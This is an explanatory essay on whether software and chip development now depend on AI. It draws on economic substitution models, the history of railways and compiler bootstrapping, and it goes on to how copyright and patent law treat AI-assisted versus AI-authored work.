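# Does modern computing depend on AI, and what would that mean for automated research?

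## The claim that computing now depends on AI

People use computers to make new computer hardware, chiefly chips, and the software that runs on it. Over the past decade, they have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) for this work too. Machine-learning systems arrange parts of new chips. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write program code and have begun to write chip designs. Many people in the industry conclude that computing can no longer advance without AI. Some also argue that because AI is itself software running on chips, AI that improves software and chips also improves AI, so progress should reinforce itself.

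The claim that computing needs AI has a strong form and a weak one. New Atlas' *Singularity alert*, a magazine article on chip design from late 2024, makes the strong claim that today's chips "could not possibly be designed without AI somewhere in the mix". In a podcast interview that autumn, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, made the same claim about one product. He credited AI chip designers with Hopper, a generation of Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that run much of today's AI), and said "we couldn't build Hopper without it" (transcript in Wallstreetcn's *Jensen Huang*, 2024). In January 2026 Synopsys (2026), one of the largest makers of chip-design software, called AI in chip design "no longer optional".

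The weak form of the claim is that without AI the same software and chips would still arrive, but later or with more people working on them. This is much easier to support. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job* gives an example from William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist. Each time Nvidia moves to a new manufacturing process, it has to adapt its library of 2,500 to 3,000 standard cells, the small ready-made circuits that chips are built from. The job used to take eight engineers about ten months. A machine-learning system now does it overnight on a single GPU. *AI Reinvents Chip Design*, an earlier Communications of the ACM article based partly on interviews with Dally, put the old effort at eight to ten people for "weeks or months", so the exact saving is uncertain, but large on either account. Dally also said that AI is still "a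 long way" from designing chips without human input.

People who assert the strong form tend to defend it with reasons that support only the weak one. Huang's explanation for the Hopper remark was that human engineers have too little time to explore enough possible designs. At a Synopsys event in 2026, as Synopsys reported, he named engineering capacity as the main constraint on innovation, ahead of technology. Cadence, Synopsys's main rival, argues that AI is necessary to keep up with demand for chips and to cope with a shortage of skilled labour, according to Bloomberg's *Cadence Touts AI as Way to Speed Design, Cope With Labor Crunch* (2026). All of this may be true, and all of it is about time and staff. (These companies also sell the tools in question, or the chips on which the tools run.)

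The strong form of the claim still has some merit. A chip that reaches the market four years late may have no buyers, and then making it slowly is little better than being unable to make it. Whether a delay amounts to dependence varies with the activity and how long the tool would be unavailable.

### From source code to a running program

A programmer writes source code, which is text in a language such as C. A processor executes only machine code, a long sequence of numbers that encode tiny operations, such as adding two values or fetching one from memory. A program called a compiler translates source code into machine code. It breaks the text into its grammatical parts, checks them against the rules of the language, and rearranges the operations so that they run faster with the same result. A second program, the linker, joins this code to libraries of existing code. The operating system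 then copies the result into memory, and the processor starts at the first instruction. Some languages, such as Python, usually rely on an interpreter, a program that carries out other programs step by step.

Once code is written, it is processed by fixed rules, so a compiler treats a line the same way whether a person or a language model typed it. AI therefore comes in mainly when someone decides what the program should do and writes it, and again when tests fail and the code needs fixing. A coding agent, an AI system that plans, writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with little human input, calls the compiler just as a programmer would, only more often. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, pointed out at a 2026 conference that human developers rarely worry about how long a C compiler takes to start, but that such delays will hold back agents that work far faster than people, as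 reported in Computer Weekly's *Advancing to the next frontier of AI*.

### From specification to factory

A chip starts as a specification of what it must do. Engineers turn the specification into code in a hardware description language such as Verilog. This code, called RTL (for "register-transfer level"), describes how data move between storage elements as the chip's clock ticks. Synthesis software converts the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Other software positions the gates and draws the wires, which produces the layout. Final checks, called signoff, test whether signals will arrive on time and whether a factory can manufacture the layout. Engineers call all this software electronic design automation (EDA).

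The factory transfers the layout to a silicon wafer by shining light through patterned plates, called reticles, onto the wafer's light-sensitive coating. Light bends and blurs at this scale, so engineers first simulate how it will pass through the optics and react with the coating. NVIDIA described this simulation, called computational lithography, as the largest computing workload in chip design and manufacturing, at tens of billions of processor hours a year.

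A company can often correct a faulty program within hours. Youngman, Sestito and Prodromakis (2026) point out in *LLMs in Digital EDA* that a fault in a finished chip can force the company to manufacture it again, which costs millions of dollars and takes months. This is one reason to doubt that chip design will simply follow the same path as programming. In DoNews' Chinese article *想用AI造芯片？* ("Want to Build Chips with AI?", 2026), a researcher at a company that builds large models expects chip design to be the next coding, with AI first making engineers 30% more efficient, then designing simple chips from end to end, and finally improving its own designs. An engineer with almost ten years in digital chip design laughed at the comparison, because code is only part of designing a chip.

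### Three things that go by the name of AI

*Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) divides chip-design tools into three kinds, and people in this debate sometimes call each of them AI.

*Conventional search and optimisation software*, which includes compilers, follows procedures that programmers wrote. A placement program, for example, may try many arrangements of gates and keep those with shorter wires. Engineers set the limits, start the tool and inspect its reports. Computer scientists have long taught heuristic search as a branch of AI, but these programs don't learn from data.

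*Machine learning for a single design task* learns from examples or by trial and error, but it does only one job. Nvidia's standard-cell system is one example. Another is Google DeepMind's AlphaChip, which places the components of a chip in hours, where human designers took weeks. According to New Atlas, AlphaChip has contributed layouts to every generation of Google's own AI chips since 2020.

*Language-model agents* take instructions in ordinary words, run design tools, read the error messages and revise their work. They are recent. Of the 115 such systems that Liu and colleagues surveyed in the research literature on chip design, one dates from 2023, 25 from 2024, 46 from 2025 and 43 from the first eight months of 2026. In July 2026, Synopsys and Nvidia presented chip-design agents that they describe as fully autonomous and long-running (Synopsys 2026).

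Terms for AI are used loosely enough to cause confusion. Communications of the ACM, for example, contrasts "classical AI" with generative AI. The term seems to refer to machine learning there, but an older computer scientist would take it to mean search and hand-written rules.

Whether the strong claim is true depends on what "AI" means. If it means conventional software, the claim is plainly true. By 2021 engineers could fit 50 billion transistors on a chip the size of a fingernail, and nobody could position that many by hand. But in this sense chip design has depended on "AI" for decades, just as programming has depended on compilers, so the dependence is not new.

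If AI means machine learning for single tasks, the strong claim looks exaggerated and the weak one looks right. Hopper is a good case to check because Huang chose it. According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA H100 GPU has nearly 13,000 AI-designed arithmetic circuits*, Nvidia designs most of its new GPUs with EDA tools. For the H100, the main Hopper chip, it added a machine-learning method that produced nearly 13,000 small arithmetic circuits. These were smaller and faster than the alternatives and used less power. But alternatives did exist, and one of the Nvidia researchers behind the method remarked that such circuits "were once the craft of human experts". This evidence suggests that without machine learning, Nvidia would have had a somewhat worse Hopper or a later one. Huang may have had further uses of AI in mind, and many small losses could add up to a serious one, but that would still be less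 serious than having no chip.

The strong form of the claim was false of language-model agents when New Atlas printed it. The same article says generative AI in chip design is at an early stage and works mainly as an assistant that answers engineers' questions. The H100 dates from 2022, before the earliest agent in the survey by Liu and colleagues. By the end of 2026, agents can do much more. The startup Architect Labs announced an AI accelerator, Redwood, for which two people wrote the specification and an AI system did the design and verification in under two weeks. Wallstreetcn's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款！* adds that Redwood so far runs on a reprogrammable chip, not on its own silicon. This is striking evidence of what agents can do, but it doesn't show that computing depends on them, because a conventional team might have produced the same design given more time.

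Agents also depend on the older software. In the systems that Youngman and colleagues review, the language model proposes a design and conventional EDA tools enforce its correctness. They cite one result in which 44.2% of designs that had passed their tests then failed a formal equivalence check, which compares the logic of two designs mathematically. The agents need the conventional tools to tell a good design from a merely plausible one, but the tools still work without the agents.

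Software has less of a middle category, and the argument there is mostly about coding agents. Programmers wrote operating systems, databases and web browsers long before any language model could help them, so the strong form of the claim has to be that today's companies, with their present staff and the amount of code they maintain, could not carry on as they do without AI.

### The argument in four premises

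The step from "AI helps to make computers" to "AI is speeding up its own progress" takes four premises.

1. AI takes part in making most new software and chips.
2. This makes the development of software and chips dependent on AI.
3. AI is itself software running on chips, so better tools for making software and chips yield better AI.
4. This loop is strong enough to speed progress up.

A single New Atlas article moves from design tools to a "reinforcement loop" that could lead to the singularity, a point at which each generation of machines improves itself faster than the last. By August 2026, leading AI developers were saying that this point had arrived, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

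The evidence for the first premise is counts, such as the share of new code that AI produces or the number of chips whose designers used it. A Synopsys architect said in 2023 that over 300 commercial chips designed with the company's AI were in production. Such a count needs a total to compare it with and a rule for what qualifies, since AI may have laid out one block of a chip or nearly all of it. Even a perfect count would not be evidence for the second premise, because a widely used tool may not be necessary. For example, almost every office document passes through a spell-checker, but offices would manage without one.

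Testing for dependence requires looking at what happens when AI is unavailable. Service outages can show this, as can experiments in which some people work with AI and others without it. It also matters whether a company still employs people who could do the work without AI. A vendor's claim that its product is indispensable is weak evidence.

Premise 3 is almost a truism in its general form, so it is more useful to trace particular improvements. AlphaChip helps lay out the Google AI chips that run Gemini, Google's language model, so a design tool does contribute to better AI. But AlphaChip is a separate system, and a better Gemini does not by itself improve its placement of components. The feedback is more direct when a model improves the software that trains its successor, or the chip it runs on. Architect Labs reports that models running on the Redwood chip found improvements to the chip's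 timing and low-level software.

Computing has long had loops of this general kind. Programmers use one version of a compiler to compile the next, and engineers design chips on computers that contain earlier chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues observe in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that the term "recursive self-improvement" could cover almost any technology in history if it means only that a technology contributes to its own improvement. Other authors reserve the term for full automation of the process, or for cases in which progress accelerates.

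Only measurement can settle how strong the loop is, meaning how much a given gain in AI raises the pace of the next gain when the number of researchers and the supply of computing power are held fixed. "Speed progress up" can mean only that AI research moves faster than it would without AI, or it can mean self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps getting faster even after human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stop growing. Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September 2026 that the loop was still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, though it appeared to be strengthening.

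The argument also requires "AI" to mean the same thing throughout, and in practice it often does not. Dependence is easiest to show for conventional design software, but the loop in premise 4 involves language models that can do research. A person can accept that no modern chip could exist without placement software without accepting any claim about models that improve themselves.

Premise 2 may not be needed, because AI could double the pace of AI research at a laboratory whose staff could still do all of the work without it. Dependence also doesn't necessarily lead to runaway progress. Engineers depend almost completely on compilers, and compilers have not set off any.

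## What it means to depend on a tool

"Depend" can refer to at least four relations between a tool and a piece of work:

- Somebody used the tool to make the thing.
- The makers needed the tool to get this result at this cost, in money and time.
- The finished thing needs the tool to keep running.
- Nothing could replace the tool: no other tool, and no number of people, could do its job.

Suppose a coding agent writes a payroll program for a small firm in a week. The firm probably needed AI to get the program at that price. But the program adds up wages by fixed rules, so it will run next month whether or not the agent still exists, and a programmer could have written it in a couple of months. In contrast, people may have written all the code for a customer-service chatbot by hand, but it passes each customer's question to a language model and can't answer when the model is down. Even then,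 the firm could replace the AI with staff answering phones.

Because one of these relations can hold without the others, it helps to define dependence as the loss that withdrawing the tool would cause, for a given activity and length of time. Dependence is then a matter of degree, and the claim "programming depends on AI" is incomplete without the kind of programming and the length of time.

### Existing work and new work

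When a company reports how much of its code AI writes, it is usually describing the flow of new work, but people mostly use the stock of programs and chips that already exist. If a company with 100 million lines of human-written code adds 10 million lines in a year, and AI writes 80% of the additions, AI will have written 8 million of the company's 110 million lines, or about 7%.

Once compiled, those 8 million lines can run indefinitely without the AI that wrote them. A chip also works without the AI used to design it, because the factory has fixed its layout in silicon. But a product that calls a model while it runs, like the chatbot, still depends on that model.

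Existing programs still need upkeep, because attackers find security holes, tax rules change, and new phones stop supporting old software. If programmers lost the tool they use for updates, these programs would work at first but then become less useful. The problem would be worse for code that an agent wrote and no employee has read. A person could still learn it from the source text, but that would take time.

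### The economist's test

Economists call an input essential if output falls to zero without it. A common formula for testing this is

Y = (aA^r + (1 − a)L^r)^(1/r)

Here Y is output, such as the working software an industry produces in a year, A is the amount of AI it uses, L is human labour, and a is the weight on AI. The substitution parameter r (Groth 2015, *Natural Resources and Economic Growth*) determines how easily one input can replace the other. This is usually measured by the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r). An elasticity of 2 means that if AI becomes 1% more expensive relative to labour, firms cut their use of AI relative to labour by about 2%.

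If a = 0.2 and A = L = 1, output is 1. When r is positive, removing the AI but keeping the same people eliminates the AI term and leaves output at 0.8^(1/r). With an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5 and output is 0.8 squared, or 0.64, a loss of 36%. With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and the formula becomes Y = 1/(0.2/A + 0.8/L). As A shrinks towards zero, 0.2/A grows without limit and output falls to zero.

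| Elasticity of substitution | r | Loss if half the AI goes | Loss if all the AI goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 11% | 24% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 11% | 36% |
| 1.25 | 0.2 | 12% | 67% |
| 0.5 | −1 | 17% | 100% |

AI is essential in the economist's sense, however small its weight, if the elasticity of substitution between AI and other inputs is 1 or less. If the elasticity is above 1, the industry can still operate without AI, though perhaps very badly.

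In every row of the table, halving the supply of AI reduces output by between 11% and 17%, while removing all of it reduces output by anywhere from 25% to 100%. A company that has only modest losses when AI is rationed has therefore learned little about what it would lose if AI were withdrawn completely.

Before language models existed, A was zero, but programmers still produced software. So if the formula fits at all, the elasticity of substitution between language models and programmers must be above 1 in the long run. The same reasoning doesn't work for conventional placement software, because designers of modern chips have never worked without it.

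The formula also has weaknesses. It assumes the same elasticity from plentiful AI to none, but nobody has observed today's software industry with almost no AI. It also holds labour fixed, though a company that lost its AI would probably try to hire more people.

### Why the answer changes with time

The elasticity is lower in the first week after a withdrawal than after five years. In the first week a company still has the same staff, plans and deadlines, and the people who could do the work by hand are busy or work for somebody else. Over five years it can hire and train people, simplify its products, buy different tools and drop projects that are no longer profitable. Economists call this the Le Chatelier principle. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) illustrates it with a glass furnace, which probably cannot switch from gas to fuel oil overnight but may well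 do so given time, as at least one German glassmaker's did.

Germany's loss of Russian gas in 2022 is about as close as economics comes to an experiment in taking away an input that many people called indispensable. Germany had been buying about 55% of its gas from Russia. The head of the chemical company BASF asked whether Germans wanted to destroy their entire economy, and studies funded by trade unions and a business association predicted that output would fall by 6% to 12%. Moll, Schularick and other economists had predicted a fall of 1% to 3%. Russia then cut the supply, German gas use fell by about 20%, and the economy shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter of 2022 and then stagnated.

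Moll and colleagues explain the gap with a version of the formula above. Gas made up about 1% of the German economy. If nothing could replace it (an elasticity of zero), a 20% cut in gas would reduce output by 20%. With an elasticity of just 0.05, the loss would be 2.7%.

They also explain why people in industry expected so much worse. A plant manager who says that a process cannot run without gas is often right about that process, and production in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals and glass did fall by up to 20%. But the plant's customers can import the ammonia or the glass, so the economy as a whole adapts more easily than any one plant. Similarly, an engineering manager who says "we couldn't do this without AI" may be right about the team even if the industry could manage without it.

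The comparison with AI is limited because these economists are assessing their own forecast, and because Germany replaced much of the Russian gas with gas from other countries. A company that loses one AI supplier could similarly switch to another, but it would have no alternative if every supplier stopped at once.

### What American railways were worth

It is hard to measure the elasticity for a tool that nobody has taken away. Economic historians have the same problem with railways. Many of them once thought the United States could not have grown as it did in the nineteenth century without railways, and they pointed to how completely railways had beaten their competitors. Boats on the Mississippi were already competing with land transport for freight in the early 1850s, and by 1889 railways carried five times as much freight as boats.

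Fogel (1962), in *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth*, objected that this showed only that railways were cheaper, perhaps by very little. He imagined a Chicago wheat shipper who makes a profit of nine cents a bushel. If rail saves him two cents a bushel, his profit rises by 22%, which is reason enough to stop using boats. Yet if every shipper did the same, the country would save only $3.3 million, far too little to make railways indispensable.

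He instead calculated what he called the social saving. He took the farm goods that moved between regions in 1890, estimated what it would have cost to move them between the same places without railways, and subtracted the actual cost. The result depends heavily on what replaces the train. Moving a ton one mile cost about 25 cents by wagon and less than a cent by rail, so if wagons had been the only alternative, the saving would have been more than a third of gross national product. But all the main Midwestern markets were on navigable water, and with boats as the alternative, the saving was about 1% of national income. In his 1964 book, he extended the method to other freight and estimated the total saving at no more than 4.7% of gross national product (Leunig 2010, *Social savings*).

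Fogel expected his method to overstate the loss, because it doesn't account for how society would have adjusted. Without railways, farmers could have grown more food near the eastern cities instead of shipping the same grain at greater expense.

Leunig reviews the objections, some of which imply a smaller saving and others a larger one. Boyd and Walton pointed out that people buy less of something when it costs more. Allowing for this cut the estimated saving on passenger travel by 45%. McClelland objected that the method uses prices where it should use costs, and assumes that canals could have carried far more freight at the same cost per ton. Albert Fishlow, another historian of the railways, used the same general method and got a figure about twice as large.

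Paul David raised the more serious objection, that the method leaves out what cheap transport does for other industries. Leunig's example is Sears, whose 1897 mail-order catalogue offered perhaps 40,000 products. Its size let Sears buy and manufacture more cheaply, and it could not have grown so large if it had relied on canals. David thought such effects might be worth ten times the social saving, but he did not name the industries where they occurred.

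*Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2024) estimates that without railways, US productivity in 1890 would have been 5.5% lower, on top of the direct cost of worse transport. The supposed upper limit on the loss was therefore too low. American manufacturers were producing less than would have been efficient, so when railways led them to expand, the extra output was worth more than it cost. If fewer people had immigrated because there were no railways, the productivity loss would have reached 27%. Extra canals would have made up only a small share of the loss.

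As with railroads, the value of a coding agent depends on what people would use instead. The next-best alternative is a programmer with a compiler, a search engine and libraries of existing code. Comparing the agent with a programmer who has none of these would repeat the mistake of comparing railroads with wagons. A tool may also add the least value where people use it most. Fishlow found that the busy trunk lines produced only 8% of the total saving, because they tended to follow routes that already had good canals. AI may likewise write the most code where programmers could most easily have written it themselves. But David's objection also applies to AI. If cheap software lets other industries expand, counting only the programmers' hours that AI saves will understate its value.

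### Compilers that compile themselves

Compilers look like an extreme case of dependence, because programmers usually need an existing compiler to make the next one. The developers of the programming language Rust wrote their first compiler in another language, OCaml, but abandoned that compiler long ago. According to rustc-dev-guide's *What Bootstrapping does*, the only way to build a modern Rust compiler is with a slightly older one. The build script downloads a recent compiler and uses it to compile the new source code. It then uses the resulting compiler to compile the same source code again, which produces the version that users receive. Only a few versions can be used to start this process. For example, according to Rust Blog's *Redesigning the Initial Bootstrap Sequence* (2025), building version 1.85.1 requires version 1.84.0, 1.85.0 or 1.85.1.

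Some of the information a compiler needs may exist only in an earlier compiled copy of it. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) describes adding a symbol for the vertical tab character to a C compiler that is itself written in C. The programmer first puts the character's number, 11, in the source code. After compiling once, the programmer can replace the number with the symbol, because the new compiler already translates the symbol to 11. From then on, the number is in the compiler's machine code but not in its source. Anyone who kept the source but lost every working copy of the compiler would have to look up the number again.

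Volunteers working on Guix, a free operating system, have replaced much of the chain of old compilers. *The Full-Source Bootstrap* describes how they build more than 22,000 software packages from a 357-byte program that does little more than turn typed digits into machine code. They use it to build a slightly more capable program, then another, until they have a simple C compiler, then an old version of the standard one, and so on up to modern software. The work is unfinished because a separate program of about 25 megabytes still directs the first steps.

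Programmers need compilers to produce software at anything like today's cost, but not to run programs they have already compiled. If every compiler vanished, people could make new ones. For anyone who writes in a compiled language, the loss would be nearly total in the first week, but it might be small after some years of hard work.

The work was hard partly because people had stopped doing it. Programmers in the GNU free-software project had set up much of this in the early 1990s, but Guix's developers found that "much of that practice was forgotten". The maintainers of important programs had also added new requirements without much thought for how anyone would rebuild those programs from nothing. For example, since 2013 people have needed a C++ compiler to build the main free C compiler.

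Programmers run compilers on their own machines, so no company can switch them all off. But most people use the leading language models over the internet, on someone else's computers. A model that people can download and run themselves is more like a compiler in this respect.

### If every AI service stopped tonight

Suppose that every AI service stops tonight, and nobody is allowed to start another. Compilers carry on, and so does conventional chip-design software.

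If language models stopped working today, the products that call them would fail by tomorrow. Something similar happened for a few hours on 3 September 2026, when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages. Mathrubhumi reported that AI code editors, office automations and company chatbots also broke down, while some models on people's own machines kept working. Many companies keep a second AI supplier in reserve, but Ticong (2026) pointed out in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* that this does little good when several suppliers fail together.

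If AI were shut down, most other software would run as it did the day before. The damage on the first day would depend on what counts as AI. If the shutdown included older machine learning, it would also disable spam filters, many checks for card fraud and much of web search, which would affect many people who have never used a chatbot.

After a year, the main loss is in new work. Companies release less software and take longer to fix security holes. Factories still make the chips they made before, but new designs arrive late. Some specialised AI tools would be fairly easy to replace in that time. Nvidia, for instance, could have gone back to adapting its standard cells by hand and finished within the year, if it could still find people who knew how.

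The shutdown would also free the data centres, electricity and thousands of skilled engineers now used to build and run AI. An estimate of the loss has to subtract what they would produce elsewhere. Chip companies might not welcome the change, because many of their largest customers buy chips to run AI. Losing those customers could well slow chip development more than losing the design tools would.

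After ten years without AI, people would have rebuilt most of their ability to work without it. There might be very little they could make in 2026 but not in 2036. But they could be much further behind a world that had kept its AI than they were after one year. If, for illustration, computing improved by 30% a year with AI and 20% without it, the world without AI would be 8% behind after one year and 55% behind after ten. If AI instead made work cheaper by a fixed proportion without changing the rate of improvement, the gap wouldn't compound, and it would shrink as people adapted.

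The date of the shutdown matters too. In 2026, anyone who has been writing software or designing chips for more than about five years learned to do it without language models. Most of them are still working and could teach others. If the same shutdown came in 2056, nearly all of them would have retired, and their successors might have to recover the old methods from documents, as the volunteers at Guix did.

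## The difference between AI assistance and AI authorship

Taking AI away would show how much people need it, but not who made the programs and chips they already have. AI can write a program that people could have written without it, though people who read that AI "wrote" a program often conclude that the program needed AI.

In AI-assisted work, a person makes the main design decisions and an AI tool supplies suggestions, searches or drafts. In AI-authored work, an AI system makes most of the design decisions and produces the result, whether or not a person approves it. To apply these definitions, it helps to split authorship into five roles:

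- choosing the goal, such as making a website load faster
- making the design decisions, such as which pages to store in advance and for how long
- producing the text of the program or the layout of the chip
- checking the result, by reading it, testing it or both
- answering for it, which means taking the blame and putting things right when it fails

Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system), shared these roles with an AI system in October 2026. The kernel slowed down when many processors read the same file at once, and several developers had tried to fix this over the years. According to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026), Torvalds used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which wrote the new code, the tests and the first documentation, and reviewed the code under his direction. Torvalds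 ran the speed tests himself. The new code was 23 times faster in an artificial test, though he expected a much smaller gain in real use. Other developers then found a race condition, a fault that appears only when operations happen in an unlucky order, and Torvalds handed the work to a developer who had worked on the same problem before.

Most of the roles here are easy to assign, but design is hard because "under his direction" could mean he gave a detailed plan or a few hints.

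### Six cases

| Case | Goal | Design decisions | Text or layout | Checking | Answering for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A compiler's output | Programmer | Programmer, except for low-level details | Compiler | Tests; hardly anyone reads it | Programmer |
| Accepted autocomplete | Programmer | Programmer | Programmer and AI | Programmer | Programmer |
| An agent's patch, reviewed line by line | Programmer | Mostly the agent | Agent | Programmer and tests | Programmer |
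| An agent's patch, merged unread | Programmer | Agent | Agent | Tests, if any | Programmer |
| A chip layout found by a learned search | Engineers | Engineers for what the chip does, AI for where parts go | AI | Engineers and conventional design tools | Chip company |
| A whole program built from a one-page specification | Writer of the page | Agent, wherever the page is silent | Agent | Agent's tests, and people trying it out | Whoever releases it |

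A compiler produces all of the machine code and makes many small choices, such as which values to keep in the processor's fastest storage. Still, few people would call it an author. The source code determines what the program will do, and a correct compiler can't change that.

Autocomplete is assistance when it finishes a line that the programmer already had in mind. When it offers a forty-line function that the programmer had no idea how to write, its contribution is closer to a patch written by an agent. The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* draw a similar boundary, exempting tools that complete names or fill in common patterns but covering a new function that a chatbot wrote.

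A programmer who reads every line of an AI agent's patch (a proposed change to a program) can reject any part of it. But approving a decision is different from making it, just as an editor who approves every sentence of a novel has not written the novel. A reviewed patch is therefore AI-authored if the agent worked out the design, and AI-assisted if the programmer planned it first or reworked much of it afterwards.

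A headline about an "AI-designed chip" could refer to AI authorship or AI assistance, depending on what "design" covers. A system such as AlphaChip decides where the components go, so the layout is AI-authored, but the chip as a whole is AI-assisted because engineers decide what the components are and what the chip will do.

A one-page specification holds about 500 words, and the program an agent writes from it might have 20,000 lines. The page may state that customers can cancel an order, but not what happens if the warehouse has already packed it. The agent decides that and hundreds of similar points, so the program is AI-authored. Architect Labs' Redwood chip looks similar, since two people wrote the specification and an AI system did the rest, although a long and exact specification would have left less for the AI to decide.

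People choose the goal in all six cases, but that isn't guaranteed either. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* includes a procedure for AI systems that look for bugs. The assistant finds a bug, tries to write a small program that triggers it, writes and tests a fix, and drafts the explanation. It must leave the result for a person to review and never send anything itself. If the person asked only for bugs in general, the AI system has also chosen the particular goal, though the person still reviews the patch and is responsible for it.

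### Does approval make someone the author?

Some people argue that whoever specifies a piece of work and approves the result remains its author, no matter how it was done. The work would not exist without that person's request, and that person could have rejected it and will take the blame if it fails. We already apply this reasoning to architects, who don't lay bricks, and to programmers, who don't read machine code.

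Torvalds has made the comparison with compilers himself. In October 2026, another kernel developer, Laurent Pinchart, argued that the project still needed clear expectations about AI. According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), Torvalds replied sarcastically that the project should also forbid compilers, so that developers could prove they understood their programs by writing them in assembly code, which lists the processor's operations one by one.

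The reply to this argument is that a person who approves work without understanding it leaves the decisions to whoever or whatever produced it. An architect knows where the stairs go even without laying any bricks. A client who asks for three bedrooms and signs the drawings without looking at them has commissioned the house but hasn't designed it.

The comparison with compilers also fails for code that nobody has read. Two correct compilers given the same source code should produce programs that behave alike, apart from speed and a few cases the language leaves open, but two agents given the same one-paragraph request will probably produce programs that differ in ways users notice. Torvalds has conceded part of this. Brown (2027), in *Zack's Kernel News*, quotes him as writing that AI makes the result "potentially much more subtle", though he did not think the issue was new. He does not defend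 unread code either, since his condition for using any tool is that developers understand what they are doing.

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to keep customers of an online shop logged in between visits. The agent's patch passes the shop's existing tests, and the programmer merges it without reading it. The agent has decided that a login lasts thirty days and that it stays valid after the customer changes the password. The second decision is bad because a thief who has logged in to the account will stay logged in.

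The first argument is right that the programmer chose the goal and has to answer for the theft. But the patch is AI-authored, because the programmer never considered how long a login should last or what a password change should do, and it is hard to see how those decisions could be the programmer's.

However, the reply goes too far if it makes reading the code the test of authorship. If the programmer had asked for a thirty-day login that ends when the password changes, specified where to store it, and written a test for each requirement, merging the patch unread would have been much more like using a compiler. A better test is whether the person's instructions and checks would have ruled out a different decision on the points that matter. They ruled out almost nothing in the original example, but would have settled nearly everything in this one. Line-by-line review usually falls between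 the two, because the reviewer blocks the choices they object to and leaves the rest to the agent.

A programmer can let an agent make every decision, but the programmer or the employer will still be responsible for the result, because the agent can't pay damages or lose its job.

### What copyright protects

Courts, government offices and software projects have all had to distinguish human work from AI work. Courts and government offices do so to decide who, if anyone, gets exclusive rights under copyright and patent law, and the Linux project does so to establish who is responsible for a patch. None of them is trying to measure how much of the result AI caused.

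*Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (U.S. Copyright Office, 2025) states the basic American position that copyright protects the output of generative AI only where a human author "has determined sufficient expressive elements". A person can meet this condition if their own work is still visible in the output, or if they arrange AI material creatively. The law firm Sidley's *U.S. Copyright Office Issues Report on Artificial Intelligence and Copyrightability* points out that a work does not lose protection when AI is used only to assist.

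The US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone give a person too little control over the output to be its author, and it rejected the argument that repeatedly revising the prompt changes this. Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* describes the Office's example, an AI image of a cat in a robe. The image matched the prompt, but the prompt hadn't specified the cat's breed, pose or expression, or the out-of-place human hand. This is close to the reasoning about the unread login patch, where the thirty days correspond to the cat's breed.

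The courts have ruled on a simpler case. In 2019 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register the copyright in a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. According to the law firm Sterne Kessler, he listed his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as the only author and himself as the owner. The Copyright Office refused. In 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington agreed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, holding that copyright requires human authorship, as another firm, Knobbe Martens, explains. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined, without comment, to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*).

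That leaves the appeals court's ruling in place, but the ruling is narrow. According to Artificial Inventor Project's *Thaler v Perlmutter*, Thaler's side had asked the Supreme Court about works "without a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person". Because Thaler claimed no part in creating the picture, the courts did not have to decide how much a person must contribute when making something with an AI system. Most software that people write with agents falls into that undecided area.

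Copyright is a poor guide to who did the important thinking in a program, since it protects the way a program expresses an idea and not the idea itself. Suppose a programmer invents a much faster way to sort records, explains it to an AI agent in a paragraph and uses the agent's code unchanged. The programmer supplied what makes the program valuable but might have little or no copyright in the code. Someone else might arrange twenty routine pieces of AI-written code in an original way and own the copyright in the arrangement.

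### Who counts as an inventor

The programmer with the sorting method might do better under patent law, which can protect how an invention works. In American law, the inventor is whoever conceived the invention, meaning whoever formed a definite idea of the complete, working thing in their own mind. The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Revised inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* (November 2025) applies the same standard whether or not anyone used AI, and allows only natural persons to be inventors.

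The guidance replaced a February 2024 version that came closer to measuring how much AI contributed. The earlier version required examiners to assess a person who had worked with an AI system using the Pannu factors, a test courts use to decide whether each of several people contributed enough to count as a joint inventor. Digital Policy Alert's *Patent and Trademark Office released Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* explains that the Office now holds that the factors apply only between people, since an AI system is not a person and cannot be a joint inventor. Examiners therefore ask only whether a person conceived the invention and no longer weigh that person's share against the AI's.

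The patent lawyers Rich and Borella (2025) see this as a change of emphasis under a new administration, because both versions rest on the same court decisions. They expect examiners to be more willing to grant patents. According to Goodwin's *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), an American application cannot list an AI tool as an inventor, even if it relies on a foreign application that does for an earlier filing date.

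An AI system could supply the decisive suggestion for an invention without being named on the patent. The number of AI inventors named on American patents would be zero however much AI had contributed.

### What the Linux kernel requires

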